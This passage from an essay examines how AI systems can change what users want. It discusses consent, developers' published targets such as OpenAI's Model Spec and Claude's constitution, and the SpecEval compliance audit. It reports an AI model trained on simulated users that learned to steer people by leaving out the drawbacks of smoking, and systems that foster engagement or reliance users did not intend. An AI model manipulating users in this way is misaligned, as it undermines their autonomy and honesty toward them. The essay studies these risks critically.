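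*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) applies the idea to people whose moral judgements shift over time. It suggests that an AI should probably follow a shift that came from thinking over all the information and might ignore other shifts, so developers have to know the mechanism behind a change before they can respond to it. This is difficult, since publishers in the game trials had hundreds of thousands of players' records and still could not tell a stronger desire from greater skill or a better bargain.

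Many influences also fall between persuasion and deceit. A hidden change in difficulty involves no false statement, but it doesn't give the player a reason to play either. A capable system could obey a ban on lying and still steer people by choosing which truths to mention, as the model trained on simulated users learned to do when it left out the drawbacks of smoking. Nobody chooses the upbringing that forms their first tastes, so a rule that rejected every preference with an unchosen cause would leave an AI with no preferences to serve.

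A modest technical step would be to let people score a change in their preferences separately from what the AI does to cause it. In the puzzle game, the original player's −100 combines her dislike of the pushes with her dislike of becoming someone who craves them. Carroll and colleagues note that their model doesn't score the second separately, and suggest adding a way to do so. A player could then accept the pushes but not the craving, or a taste for chess but not one for loot boxes. Her later self might still disagree about the change, but the AI would at least have a record of what she said before it started influencing her.

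### Consent and the freedom to leave

A sceptic could say this asks too much. Advertisers, teachers, therapists and political campaigns change what people want, and society manages without a theory of which self's preferences should count. People choose the products they use and can stop using them. Relying on consent and the freedom to leave also has a practical advantage over the other approaches, since nobody has to decide for a player which of her desires are genuine.

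The freedom to leave protects people well from influence that makes them less satisfied, but much less from influence that makes them more satisfied. Disillusioned readers abandon a site full of clickbait, and the site loses money. But by the second day of pushes, the player deciding whether to delete the game already scores a day without pushes at −100. The theorem on long horizons concerns changes of this second kind, in which the changed person is better off by their new standards and so has no reason to leave.

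Consent at the start could fill the gap if players knew what they were agreeing to. The phone-use experiment suggests that they would give little weight to the habit they were forming, even if they could predict it. An off switch that players set before playing, and can't immediately undo later, would be a stronger safeguard than a consent checkbox. But a lasting limit can also bind someone who has changed her mind for good reasons, as in the example of Alice's burger.

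### The targets developers have published

The companies that train chatbots have begun to say publicly what they want their models to aim for. None names a formula like the eight above, but their statements imply a view about whose judgement counts.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) described a commitment to optimise for benefit to users, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. That rules out treating engagement as a goal in itself, as Electronic Arts' difficulty system does. It doesn't settle which of the player's two selves should judge what benefits her, since the one with the craving would say that every extra hour was doing her good.

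In October, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. One of the new version's five values is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

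OpenAI's updated Model Spec, as quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" or "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should consider how a user might respond to more information or time to think, and raise those points with her when appropriate. It should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. If she is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can help her reflect, but she decides whether to send it.

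The email is a fairly easy case, because the AI didn't make her angry. Mowshowitz complains more generally that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who has talked to a warm chatbot every evening for a year and now asks it to message her whenever she misses a day. More information might not change her mind, and those conversations may be part of the reason she wants the messages.

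In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask Anthropic's Claude models to consider a user's immediate desires, deeper goals, right to make her own decisions, and long-term wellbeing. Claude should not flatter people or encourage excessive engagement or reliance if this isn't in their genuine interest. Acceptable reliance is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and Claude can simply provide it. But if she has said she wants to improve her skills, the same help might be a disservice. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

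The constitution also says that Claude should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship is valuable and not because they feel compelled to. To keep this from becoming paternalism, the constitution draws on the common human wisdom that moralising is wrong, as are flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation.

Of the eight objectives, privileged reward is the closest to reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, with the reflective self as the privileged one. The trusted-friend standard is closer to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' norms for a role. The two standards can support each other. In the case of the nightly messages, the user might endorse her reliance after careful thought because a year of conversations has changed her, but a good friend would still notice if she had stopped seeing anyone else. OpenAI's approach gives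 more weight to her present decision, once the model has helped her think about it. This lowers the risk that a company will impose its own idea of a good life, but raises the risk that the model will serve a want it helped create. Neither document specifies whether the self who reflects should be the one from before or after the year of conversations.

These are statements of intent. OpenAI says the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. To see how closely models follow such documents, *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers. One AI model wrote prompts to test each statement in a specification, a second answered them, and a third judged whether the answers complied. Anthropic's models complied most. The audit focused on cases where a developer's own model did both the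 answering and the judging, so it mainly measured whether a company's specification, model and judge agreed.

An audit of this kind can catch a model that flatters a user in one conversation. It would probably miss a model whose individual answers all looked acceptable but whose users gradually came to want more time with it than they had intended. To detect that change, a developer would have to ask users what they wanted before they started using the model and record their answers.
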